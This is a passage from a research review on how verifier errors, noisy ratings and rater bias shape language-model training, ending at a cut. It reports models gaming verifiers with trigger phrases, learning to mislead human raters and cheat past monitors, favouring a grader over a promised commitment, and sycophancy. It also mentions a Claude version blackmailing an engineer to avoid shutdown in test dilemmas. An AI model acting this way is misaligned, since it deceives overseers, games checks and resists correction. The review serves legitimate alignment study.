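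*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B tolerated even more noise. When they flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, the model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped the rewards on 30%, which corresponds to J = 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. The survey concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or there is a KL penalty.

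### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with systematic ones. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always grade correctly, and added errors to the grades. Each of the 500 training steps used new problems. The table shows the share of test problems that two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, solved on the first attempt.

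| Verifier's error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

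Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo ended 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. Systematic rejections also mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid being rejected. For example, when the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to do its calculations in Chinese. OLMo kept its reward by adding repetitive words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

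Systematically accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then received the same reward, so the models had little left to learn from and their accuracy levelled off.

The effect of the other two triggers depended on what else the model did when it used them. With "Certainly", the model began its answer with the word and then worked through the sum, usually correctly. Accuracy stopped improving because mistakes were no longer penalised. With "python", the model wrote something that looked like a program and invented its output instead of doing the arithmetic, and training reinforced this habit. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

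The verifier's initial error rate could not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues also tried about 60 three-word triggers. Two of them, "reason step by" and "to the result", each appeared in about 12–13% of the untrained model's answers. With "reason step by", final accuracy was 2%, because the model learned to repeat its instructions instead of answering. With "to the result", it was 68%, because the phrase fits naturally into a correct calculation. A rarer phrase, "let me verify", appeared in 5.9% of answers, most of which were worse than average, and the model stopped using it and reached 89%.

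In another test, Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, which lowered its initial error rate, but the models ended up worse. A one-sided tolerance probably pushes a model toward guessing consistently too high or consistently too low.

The equation from Rad and colleagues fails to predict the collapses because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. It rules out a collapse when a verifier accepts every right answer, because the TPR is then 1 and J cannot be negative. But with the "python" trigger, some wrong answers always passed and earned as much as right ones, so training could make them more common at the expense of right ones.

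When the verifier accepted wrong answers with the "python" trigger only half of the time, the models did not exploit it. At that rate, a right answer earned twice as much reward on average as a wrong one with the trigger. Using a perfect verifier at every tenth step mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required one at every second step.

Egashira and colleagues added these errors deliberately, but Gupta and Joshi describe similar cases in ordinary verifiers. One language model used as a judge tended to accept answers that merely looked like the start of reasoning. When a model was trained against that judge, 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

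### Test suites that accept wrong programs

Systematically accepting some wrong answers does not always lead to a plateau or a collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies the mistakes of MBPP, a real test suite with about three tests for each short programming task. A wrong program that passes those tests passes them every time. An extended version of the suite adds about 105 tests per task, and 15.3% of the programs that the untrained model wrote and MBPP accepted failed the added tests.

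Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 tasks for 400 steps. The reward came from MBPP's tests in five runs and from the stricter further tests in another five. For the main comparison, Zhang preregistered the method and the criterion for success, fixing both before seeing the results. MBPP's weaker tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points, but on other tasks the model trained with the stricter tests did only 0.2 percentage points better. The upper confidence limit on that difference was 0.75 points, within the preregistered margin of 1.5.

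Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that the test suite rewarded but that failed the further tests, and judged 48% of them to be wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty tests or a time limit. The share of rewarded programs that failed the further tests stayed near 15% throughout. Longer runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no growth either, though one of these experiments was too small to rule out a modest rise.

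This qualifies the conclusions of Egashira and colleagues. Their triggers worked on every problem, so a model could learn one habit and use it everywhere. A gap in MBPP's tests usually lets through a specific mistake on a single task, and Zhang found that untrained models already made the same mistakes. Training seems to have rewarded those mistakes without teaching the models a general way to exploit the tests.

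It also shows that a single value of J can hide differences between tasks. MBPP's tests separate good programs from bad ones fairly well overall, but some tasks accounted for most of the false acceptances. In about 12% of the groups in which at least one program passed MBPP's tests, every program that passed failed the further tests. Training on those groups favoured only failing programs, even though the suite's average J was positive. All of Zhang's models were small and the tasks were short, so larger models might still find more general ways to exploit gaps in the tests.

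### Noisy raters in AlpacaFarm

An older result suggests the opposite of what the verifier experiments found. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a cheap simulation of RLHF around LLaMA 7B, a model now long out of date. They collected comparisons of the model's answers from three sources: 16 human raters, 13 simulated raters made from several OpenAI models with different instructions, and GPT-4 with a single set of instructions. The researchers flipped the choices of the 13 simulated raters at random 25% of the time.

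Variability was measured by how often one rating differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 0.35 for human raters, 0.43 for simulated raters with some ratings flipped, and 0.1 for GPT-4. With ratings from the human or simulated raters, stronger optimisation first improved the model's answers and then made them worse. With GPT-4's ratings, the answers did not get worse over the range tested, which included best-of-n with n = 1,024.

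GPT-4 differs from human raters in more than its consistency, so this comparison alone doesn't show that random errors caused the decline. In a further experiment without the random flips, the 13 simulated raters still had a variability of 0.26 because they disagreed with each other, but their ratings caused no decline. Adding random flips to GPT-4's ratings did seem to cause one. Dubois and colleagues also trained reward models on ratings with 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels flipped, and 25% was the lowest rate at which best-of-n eventually made answers worse.

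The effect was large enough for people to notice. When human raters compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, they preferred the starting model's answers 44% of the time. This rose to 50% after PPO on GPT-4's ratings, but was 43% after PPO on the noisy simulated ratings, so training on the noisy ratings had brought no improvement.

### How a random error becomes a fixed one

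The label flips in AlpacaFarm were random, as were the errors in the experiments by Rad and by Egashira and colleagues, but the timing differed. In those two experiments, the verifier had a fresh chance of error each time the model wrote an answer, so a bad answer that passed once by luck was no more likely to pass the next time. In AlpacaFarm, the researchers flipped the labels once, fitted a reward model to them and then froze it. Any answer that the reward model had learned to overrate got the same high score every time the language model produced it.

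Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of answer, all equally good, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer averages four ratings of each kind, the errors in the averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the most overrated kind ends up about 1.6 points too high. Strong optimisation against these averages moves the model toward that kind of answer, and further training on the same ratings doesn't reveal the mistake. If the developer instead collects four new ratings of each kind in every round and averages all the ratings so far, the most overrated kind is only about 0.16 points too high after 100 rounds.

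Random rating errors would average out over many small corrections, but fitting a reward model once to the ratings makes those errors systematic. The reward model then acts like a sensor with a constant error, which the control loop copies in full. The model being trained can also learn to trigger that error.

In the mathematical model of preference training in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025), reversing every label in the training set exactly reverses what the trained model prefers on any new pair. If the labels were coin tosses, these preferences would therefore average to zero over many training sets, but any one training set would still give the model definite preferences, produced entirely by chance.

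More ratings would shrink these chance errors even if a developer collected them all before training. The verifier experiments had an advantage here, because a program can supply a very large number of verdicts. Rad and colleagues' runs used about 164,000 and Egashira and colleagues' runs 128,000, whereas AlpacaFarm had about 10,000 comparisons. Flipping a share ε of labels at random also reduces the information in each one. For closely matched answers, measuring a preference equally well takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 2.4 times as many for ε = 17.5%, 4 times for 25% and 11 times for 35%. So 10,000 comparisons with 25% of labels flipped carry about as much information as 2,500 clean ones. This is close to the threshold in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

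The same conversion can happen without a reward model if a verifier keeps making the same mistakes. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) put wrong answers into the answer key for mathematics problems. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, with measurable harm even at 20–30%. However, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found little loss in most cases when up to 30% of labels were wrong. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels wrong. Llama models learned the wrong labels almost as fast as the right ones, which suggests that they were memorising the labels.

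### Experiments that come close to a direct test

The claim that random errors become fixed errors in RLHF is an inference from separate experiments, which differ in their models, tasks and numbers of ratings. No published experiment appears to have trained the same model once with fixed random errors and once with fresh ones.

The ensemble experiments by Coste and colleagues provide some of the closest evidence. With 25% of the labels flipped, their five reward models disagreed far more from the start than they did with clean labels. The disagreement then grew about 2.5 times as PPO maximised the models' average score, as one would expect if the language model was moving toward answers that at least one reward model overrated. When training also penalised disagreement, the disagreement grew by only about 20%.

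All five reward models were trained on the same flipped labels, with five passes through them, and probably learned some of the same errors. This may be why averaging their scores did not prevent a decline in quality when labels were noisy. But the experiment did not include a comparison with fresh flips, so it is unclear how much of the harm came from repeating the same ones.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that 15% label noise lowered the true reward for every training method it tested. Its experiments did not use fresh label flips either.

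A direct test would use a gold model to supply the true preferences, so that researchers could flip labels at a known rate. They would train one reward model on the same flipped labels in every pass through the data, and another on the same pairs of answers with new flips in each pass. They would then optimise identical language models against the two reward models and compare the language models' true rewards at equal KL divergence. If repeating the same errors on every pass causes the harm, the language model optimised against the first reward model should get worse earlier.

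Drawing new flips on each pass also gives the second reward model more information in total, so the test would need a third reward model. The third would train on a single set of labels, each decided by majority vote among as many noisy ratings as the second model saw for that pair. If it did as well as the second, the number of ratings would matter more than whether they arrived during training.

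Researchers could also train two reward models on the same pairs with independent flips and optimise a language model against each. Errors from the flips should lead the two language models toward different bad answers. If both moved toward the same bad answers, the cause would more likely be a shared weakness in the reward models or a bias in the ratings.

A version with human ratings would be harder to interpret, because ratings collected during training cover the model's current answers, and such ratings help even when no labels are flipped. Separating this benefit from the effect of flipped labels would take four runs, using old and new ratings, each with and without added flips.

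### Training methods that allow for noise

If every label has the same chance of being flipped, and that chance is below one half, the flips make preferences look weaker but do not reverse them. For example, if people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time and a quarter of the labels are flipped, A wins 70% of the recorded comparisons. The fitted gap between their Bradley–Terry scores falls from 2.2 to 0.85.

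The usual correction replaces the training loss for each comparison with

[(1 − ε) · loss(label as recorded) − ε · loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random label flips, the corrected loss equals the loss that the true label would have given. With a flip rate ε of 0.25, it gives the recorded label a weight of 1.5 and the reversed label a weight of −0.5. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes a known flip rate in its theory, and suggests choosing the rate in practice by testing several values on held-out data. The method is meant to shrink the gap between the trained policy and the best policy to zero as the data grows. With limited data, the correction makes the loss right on average but doesn't remove the chance errors in that particular training set, and the unequal weights can make them larger.

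Other methods look for the labels most likely to be wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) estimated the strength of each preference and found that the weakest 20% of comparisons made the reward model worse, while reversing their labels improved it. Label smoothing, which trains the reward model toward a probability slightly below 1 instead of certainty, also reduced the harm from noise.

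Corrections have helped less when the verifier's answer key is faulty. Zhu and Kang found that when half the answers in the key were wrong, no improved algorithm beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2% on every test, and all of them stayed 3.1–7.3% below GRPO trained on correct answers. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers have tested most corrections against only one kind of error.

Human raters also make mistakes more often on some prompts than on others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complicated or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. A method that assumes the same flip rate for every prompt therefore corrects too much on easy prompts and too little on hard ones. If raters are wrong more than half the time on some kind of prompt, a method that assumes a flip rate below one half cannot recover the right preference there.

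## Whether stronger correction builds raters' mistakes into the model

Random rating errors average out as ratings accumulate, but a bias that all raters share does not. Training on ratings with a shared bias can go wrong in three ways. The model may adopt the raters' taste, for example by agreeing with users because raters like agreement. It may learn to make mistakes that raters don't notice. Or its answers may change what the raters believe, so that later ratings are more biased.

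There is some evidence for each of these. Most studies only compare a model before and after training, which can show that training passed on a bias but not whether *stronger* correction makes it worse. To test that, researchers have to keep the ratings fixed and vary the strength of correction, by changing β, the number of updates or the n in best-of-n.

### A taste for agreement

The best-studied bias is sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse the user's beliefs even when they are false. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) examined the human comparisons used to train chatbots. Raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Optimising answers against a reward model trained on such comparisons increased some but not all forms of sycophancy.

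Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let m_agree and m_correct be the averages over the two groups of e^(r/β), the KL-penalised optimum's weight for an answer with reward r. Their result can then be written as

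new odds of agreement = old odds × m_agree / m_correct

Sycophancy therefore rises if m_agree is larger than m_correct. When optimisation is weak, this means that agreeing answers score higher on average. When it is strong, the highest scores in each group dominate the averages, so the effect on sycophancy can reverse.

The table shows three cases, in each of which half of the answers agree before training. In the first, every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correction. In the second, agreeing answers all score 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the rest score 3. The third swaps the two groups' scores. Shapira and colleagues use a case like the second as a counterexample, and the numbers here are illustrative.

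| β | Agreement always scores higher | A few corrections score very high | A few agreeing answers score very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 54% | 46% |
| 2 | 56% | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 62% | 48% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 15% | 85% |

In the first case, the model takes on more of the raters' bias with every increase in correction. In the second, sycophancy rises a little and then nearly disappears. The third case is the worrying one for developers, because a lightly optimised model looks less sycophantic than the original and the problem shows up only with stronger optimisation.

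The formula also depends on the starting odds. A model that almost never agrees with a particular false belief has few agreeing answers to reinforce. Similarly, in the Gaussian example, a behaviour that hardly varied also hardly moved.

Raters who usually favour agreement don't necessarily produce a reward model that favours it on average. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, the reward model's average preference for agreement is the average of the log-odds with which agreeing answers beat corrections. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers win 70% of the time, and the rest are so bad that they win once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreeing answers win 63% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 9.21 ≈ −0.16, so weak optimisation would make the model slightly less sycophantic.

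### A test that varied the strength

Shapira and colleagues then measured how common this tilt toward agreement is. They used factual questions where the user either added a wrong guess or asked whether the model was sure of its first answer. In one example, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and suggests that it does. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons, which ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

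Agreeing answers received a higher average reward than corrective ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The team then applied best-of-n to two groups of prompts. As n grew, sycophancy rose in the group where agreeing answers received the higher reward and fell in the group where corrective answers did.

Of the studies of human bias discussed here, this one comes closest to testing the claim that stronger correction builds more of that bias into the model, because it changed only the strength and kept the ratings the same. But the same increase in strength made the model more truthful on the other prompts, which were the majority. The result also follows almost mathematically from the method, because the study used reward scores both to sort the prompts and to select the answers. Its main contribution is the 30–40% figure, which may itself be somewhat inaccurate. The agreeing and correcting answers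 came from different instructions to the model, so the reward models may have responded partly to differences in style.

The model was more sycophantic overall after PPO training than before it. This could happen despite the favourable majority if the tilted prompts had larger reward gaps, or if the reward model used for PPO favoured agreement more strongly than the public ones did. This before-and-after comparison can't show how sycophancy varied with the strength of training.

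Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest change to the reward that stops sycophancy from rising. Training subtracts a penalty from every answer that agrees with a false belief, equal to

λ = β · log(m_agree / m_correct)

or zero if that is negative. In the first column of the table, the penalty is 0.5 at every β, which exactly cancels the bonus for agreement. In the last column, no penalty is needed at β = 2, but it has to be 0.07 at β = 1 and 0.86 at β = 0.5. So a penalty that works for a gently trained model may be much too small for a strongly trained one.

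The penalty needs a detector that recognises agreement with false beliefs. People often imply their beliefs, and a model can endorse them by leaving things out, so any such detector will make mistakes. Training harder against the detector could teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues proved that their penalty is the smallest one that works, but did not test it in training.

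They also suggest an easier precaution, which is to have someone other than the prompt's writer rate the answers. A rater who wrote the prompt may share any misconception in it and reward answers that repeat it, and a different rater should be less likely to do so. This is a conjecture, but developers could check it by collecting both kinds of ratings for the same prompts.

### Sycophancy without biased ratings

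A model can become sycophantic even if its raters are unbiased. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) produced a sycophantic model using a grader that made no mistakes.

The team trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and the model earned a reward only for the correct answer. In separate runs, the hint was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. Training lasted 100 updates, and in each update the model answered 16 new questions eight times each. They then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints to see whether changing the hint changed the answer.

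Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time came to follow almost every wrong hint. Each question had four options, so a model that couldn't do the sum would get twice as much reward from copying a hint that was right half the time as from guessing. Training made copying more common because copied answers were often correct, although the hint played no part in the grading.

Soubki and colleagues describe this with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. Let s be an answer's score on some trait, such as 1 if it copies the hint and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies the answer's probability. Probabilities still add up to one after the update, so ω averages 1. The new average of s equals the old average of ω·s, and therefore

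change in average trait = average(ω·s) − average(s) = Cov(ω, s)

The trait spreads if the answers that training reinforces tend to have it. Setting ω = e^(r/β)/Z gives Shapira and colleagues' formula for sycophancy. The full Price equation has a second term for traits whose scores can change from one update to the next, such as those measured from the model's activations. That term is zero for a trait that anyone can identify from the text.

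The covariance closely tracked the measured rise in sycophancy during training. The team also checked the equation in a small artificial problem with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers per prompt, where they could calculate every probability exactly. A trait that never affected the reward became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated. The trait could not spread if no answer had it.

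This experiment varied the accuracy of the hints but not the strength of correction. It matters for human ratings because users are often right, so a model that agrees with them is often correct. Better raters would not remove that cause of sycophancy. Training on more questions where the user is wrong should help, because the model gains little by copying hints that are usually wrong.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

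On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In what it described as an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

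OpenAI describes a change in what the reward measured, although the episode is sometimes told as a case of optimising too hard. In the Gaussian example, suppose the primary signal prefers answers at 0, users prefer answers at b, and both scores fall away equally steeply. If user ratings make up a share w of the reward, the combined score peaks at w·b. Raising w from 0 to 0.2 moves the target by 0.2b, although the gain L stays the same. OpenAI does not report a change in β or the number of updates, so the episode shows a model adopting its users' bias but does not show that stronger correction makes a model adopt more of it.

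The fault got past OpenAI's tests. The company had tried the model on a small share of users and measured, among other things, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with good results. But the same kind of rating had also helped to train the model, so the users' ratings could hardly reveal a bias that they shared with the training data.

The warning came instead from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among those it used to decide whether to release a model. It released this one because users liked it, and later called that the wrong decision. It planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release even when user tests looked good.

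### Mistakes that raters don't notice

Someone who knows the facts can easily recognise some sycophantic answers as wrong. The problem is harder if training teaches a model to make errors that raters can't find. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this by having models answer questions about long passages and write programs. People had between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared their judgments with the known answers.

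After ordinary RLHF, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The developers had not tried to make the models misleading, but the reward depended on whether an answer was judged correct, so a convincing wrong answer could earn it.

Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct and people accept 80% of those. If they accept 40% of the wrong answers before such a shift, they approve 60% of all answers, and a third of the approved answers are wrong. If the shift raises their acceptance of wrong answers to 64%, they approve 72% of all answers, although quality has not changed, and 44% of the approved answers are wrong. The difference between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, which Rad and colleagues call J, falls from 0.40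 to 0.16. By their equation, the next round of training on these people's judgements would still improve the model, but much more slowly. If people came to accept more than 80% of the wrong answers, training would make the model worse.

In a further experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* replaced the reward with a perfect one, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. The models became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the models were not rewarded for explaining themselves well, so their explanations often left people unsure. The result supports the view that flaws in the original reward caused the harm. It also shows that human approval can mislead in both directions, since it barely reflected a real improvement.

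These comparisons were between different rewards, or between a trained model and an untrained one. None varied the strength of training on a fixed set of ratings. To test the effect of strength, an experiment could train copies of the same model with different values of β and show each copy's answers to two groups of people, one with a few minutes to judge them and the other with the answer key. If stronger correction teaches models to mislead, the gap between the two groups' verdicts should widen as β falls.

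Later work has found similar effects with automatic monitors in place of people. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) studied tasks where a flawed reward encouraged models to cheat and a monitor caught some of the cheating but made systematic errors. Penalising the flagged answers taught the models to cheat in ways that the monitor missed. Leaving the flagged answers out of training did not prevent the cheating either.

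The proposed solution keeps the monitor's verdict out of the reward, so the model earns no extra reward by hiding its cheating. When the monitor flags an answer, training changes only a set of added parameters, which the developer later deletes. Deleting them removes much of what the model learned from the flagged answers. In models with between 135 million and 8 billion parameters, this method reduced or stopped the unwanted behaviour, while performance on the intended tasks still improved.

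The method changes how the system responds to the monitor's readings but does not make the monitor more accurate. The main model can still learn cheats that the monitor misses, but training no longer pushes it toward them. A stronger penalty would be expected to increase that push.

### Following the grader instead of the developer

A model could also learn the more general habit of working out what its grader wants and providing it. As long as the grader and the developers want the same thing, such a model behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two kinds of model apart.

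They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader valued completing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies the same task, in which the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise. If the model's behaviour depends on what the grader rewards, the two copies should act differently.

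The team applied this to versions saved at different points in a training run of o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model. The run was designed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader valued completion | Broke the promise when the grader valued honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

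Each figure is based on about 300 trials. The researchers also taught the models that the grader and another authority preferred different coding styles, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions favoured the grader's style more strongly. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the models' leanings changed much less. The size of the trend varied between tests.

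This is better evidence about correction strength than a single before-and-after comparison, because the versions had received different amounts of the same training. But the later versions were also more capable and had seen more tasks, and the team did not train from the same starting point with different learning rates or penalties. The team showed that a model's behaviour had come to depend on its beliefs about the grader, which would be harmful wherever the grader is wrong, but it did not measure whether the models made more mistakes that graders overlook.

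The trend may also be specific to some training runs. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with a verifier. OpenAI's run may have produced the effect because it was longer or more varied, but the comparison doesn't establish this.

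What the reward favours seems to matter a lot. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and a version of it trained to cheat on tests. On average, the ordinary model shifted 33 percentage points toward whatever the grader preferred, and the version trained to cheat shifted 86.

### Why such habits spread

The Price equation says that a trait spreads if it goes along with reward, and several groups have recently tried to predict how fast. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats each behaviour as if it were a gene in a population. If a behaviour appears in a share π of answers and has an average advantage Ā, each batch of training adds

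κη · π · Ā

to its log-weight, where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Suppose the behaviour scores g standard deviations above the alternatives. Since GRPO subtracts the group's average, Ā is then (1 − π)·g, and the gain is κη·π(1 − π)·g. At the same g, a behaviour found in 1% of answers gains weight about 25 times more slowly than one found in half of them. A rare habit can therefore stay nearly invisible for a long time and then spread quickly.

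In this sense, stronger correction, whether from a larger κη or more batches, must make the model adopt more of every behaviour that has an advantage, including those the developers didn't want. *Beam* compared predictions of this kind with results from 318 training runs. It found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helps predict its behaviour afterwards, but that some behaviours became much more or less common during training.

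The formula tracks one behaviour at a time. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that breaks down the change in a trait during training into the separate pressures that cause it. The team tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar conclusion with a simpler mathematical model, in which enough variety let reward-seeking win even if it was very rare at the start.

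As an invented example, suppose a developer runs 10,000 updates, and each adds 0.001 to the log-odds of every strategy that worked in it. With five kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them gains from 2,000 updates, so its odds grow about sevenfold. With 100 kinds of task, the trick gains from 100 updates, and its odds grow by about a tenth. A strategy of guessing what the grader wants works on every task, so its odds grow about 22,000-fold in both cases. Honestly doing what the task requires also works on every task, so guessing what the grader wants has an advantage only where the grader makes mistakes.

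So the number of rating errors may matter less than whether the model can exploit many of them with one habit. The "python" trigger and the gaps in Zhang's coding tests differed in this way.

### When the model changes its raters

So far the raters' bias has stayed the same while the model moved toward it. People who work with a biased AI may become more biased themselves, and their next ratings would pull the model further in the same direction.

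Glickman and Sharot tested part of this loop in *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements* (2024), a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In one experiment, participants briefly saw a group of faces and judged whether they looked more happy or sad on average. Participants answered "sad" about 53% of the time, while a neural network trained on their judgments classified the faces as sad about 65% of the time. When new participants saw the network's classifications, they became more likely to judge the faces as sad.

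A classifier can turn a slight bias in the labels into a large one because it tends to choose the more likely label. If it always did so when the faces gave no other clue, a 53% majority would become 100%. People also changed their minds more often when an AI disagreed with them than when another person did. This influence can also help, since people who worked with an accurate AI became more accurate.

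In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues extended the idea to language models that learn from people who in turn learn from them. In their formal model, a group can settle on a false belief if people and the AI trust each other enough. They supported this with simulations and with records of real conversations, in which the diversity of ideas dropped after new versions of GPT came out. The drops fit the hypothesis, but other changes that came with the new versions could also explain them.

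Neither study varied how strongly the AI was corrected toward people's judgments. An extension of the Gaussian example suggests how much that could matter. It is the same kind of loop as in performative prediction, where a model changes the data that later retrain it. Suppose the model adopts a share T of the raters' bias, as before, and the raters' own bias is 1 plus a share h of the model's. At the point where both stop changing, the model's bias is

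m = T / (1 − hT)

The table takes h = 0.5.

| T | Model's bias if raters don't change | Model's bias if they do | Raters' bias if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Doubling T from 0.5 to 1 doubles the model's bias if the raters stay the same, but triples it if they absorb half of the model's bias. So when people influence each other through the model, stronger correction adds more bias than S + T = 1 suggests. But if each round of training starts from the last round's model, nothing pulls the model back toward its original behaviour, so it ends up with a bias of 2 at any correction strength. Gentler updates only make it reach that level more slowly.

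Nobody seems to have measured h for the people who rate language models. It may be close to zero for a contractor who compares two answers about an unfamiliar subject and moves on. It could be larger for regular users, such as those who gave the thumbs-up data used in the GPT-4o update, because they read the model's answers every day. Developers could estimate h by asking raters to judge the same answers before and after several weeks of working with a model.

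### Gains that go beyond the ratings

In some cases, the gains from training on imperfect ratings remain when a better-informed judge checks the results, which suggests that the training did not mainly teach models to please their raters. Zhang's model, trained on weak coding tests, did almost as well as one trained on stricter tests, and the summaries that Ziegler and colleagues checked were nearly all accurate despite the copying.

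Some training also improves behaviour in situations that it never covered. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on a fault in older versions of Anthropic's Claude, which in fictional dilemmas sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on one such test to about zero, although advising a person is quite a different task. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

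Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but it did not improve results on separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have rated both approaches a success. Kutasov and colleagues saw the difference only because they also had the audits, which the training had not targeted.

In 2026, OpenAI reported related results from reinforcement learning on realistic situations in fields such as health, law and engineering. The training rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and was a small part of a larger training mix. The resulting model improved on dozens of separate evaluations, including tests of deception, reward hacking and harmful advice. It outperformed a model that had used the same computing power on more than 80% of over 50 benchmarks.

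These results count against the idea that a model learns only its graders' quirks, since good habits can generalise in the same way as bad ones. They provide much less evidence about how strong the correction should be. Kutasov and colleagues compared different kinds of training material, and OpenAI compared models with and without the extra training. Neither comparison shows whether several times as much of the same training would have helped more, or would have started to reward answers that merely sound principled.

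## Steering a model's activations while it runs

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so a developer can adjust the strength of a correction between prompts, or even between words, and see the effect immediately. Changing a correction made through training requires training again. Steering is therefore convenient for testing ideas from control theory, and several groups have now used the theory to build steering controllers.

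### From labelled examples to a steering vector

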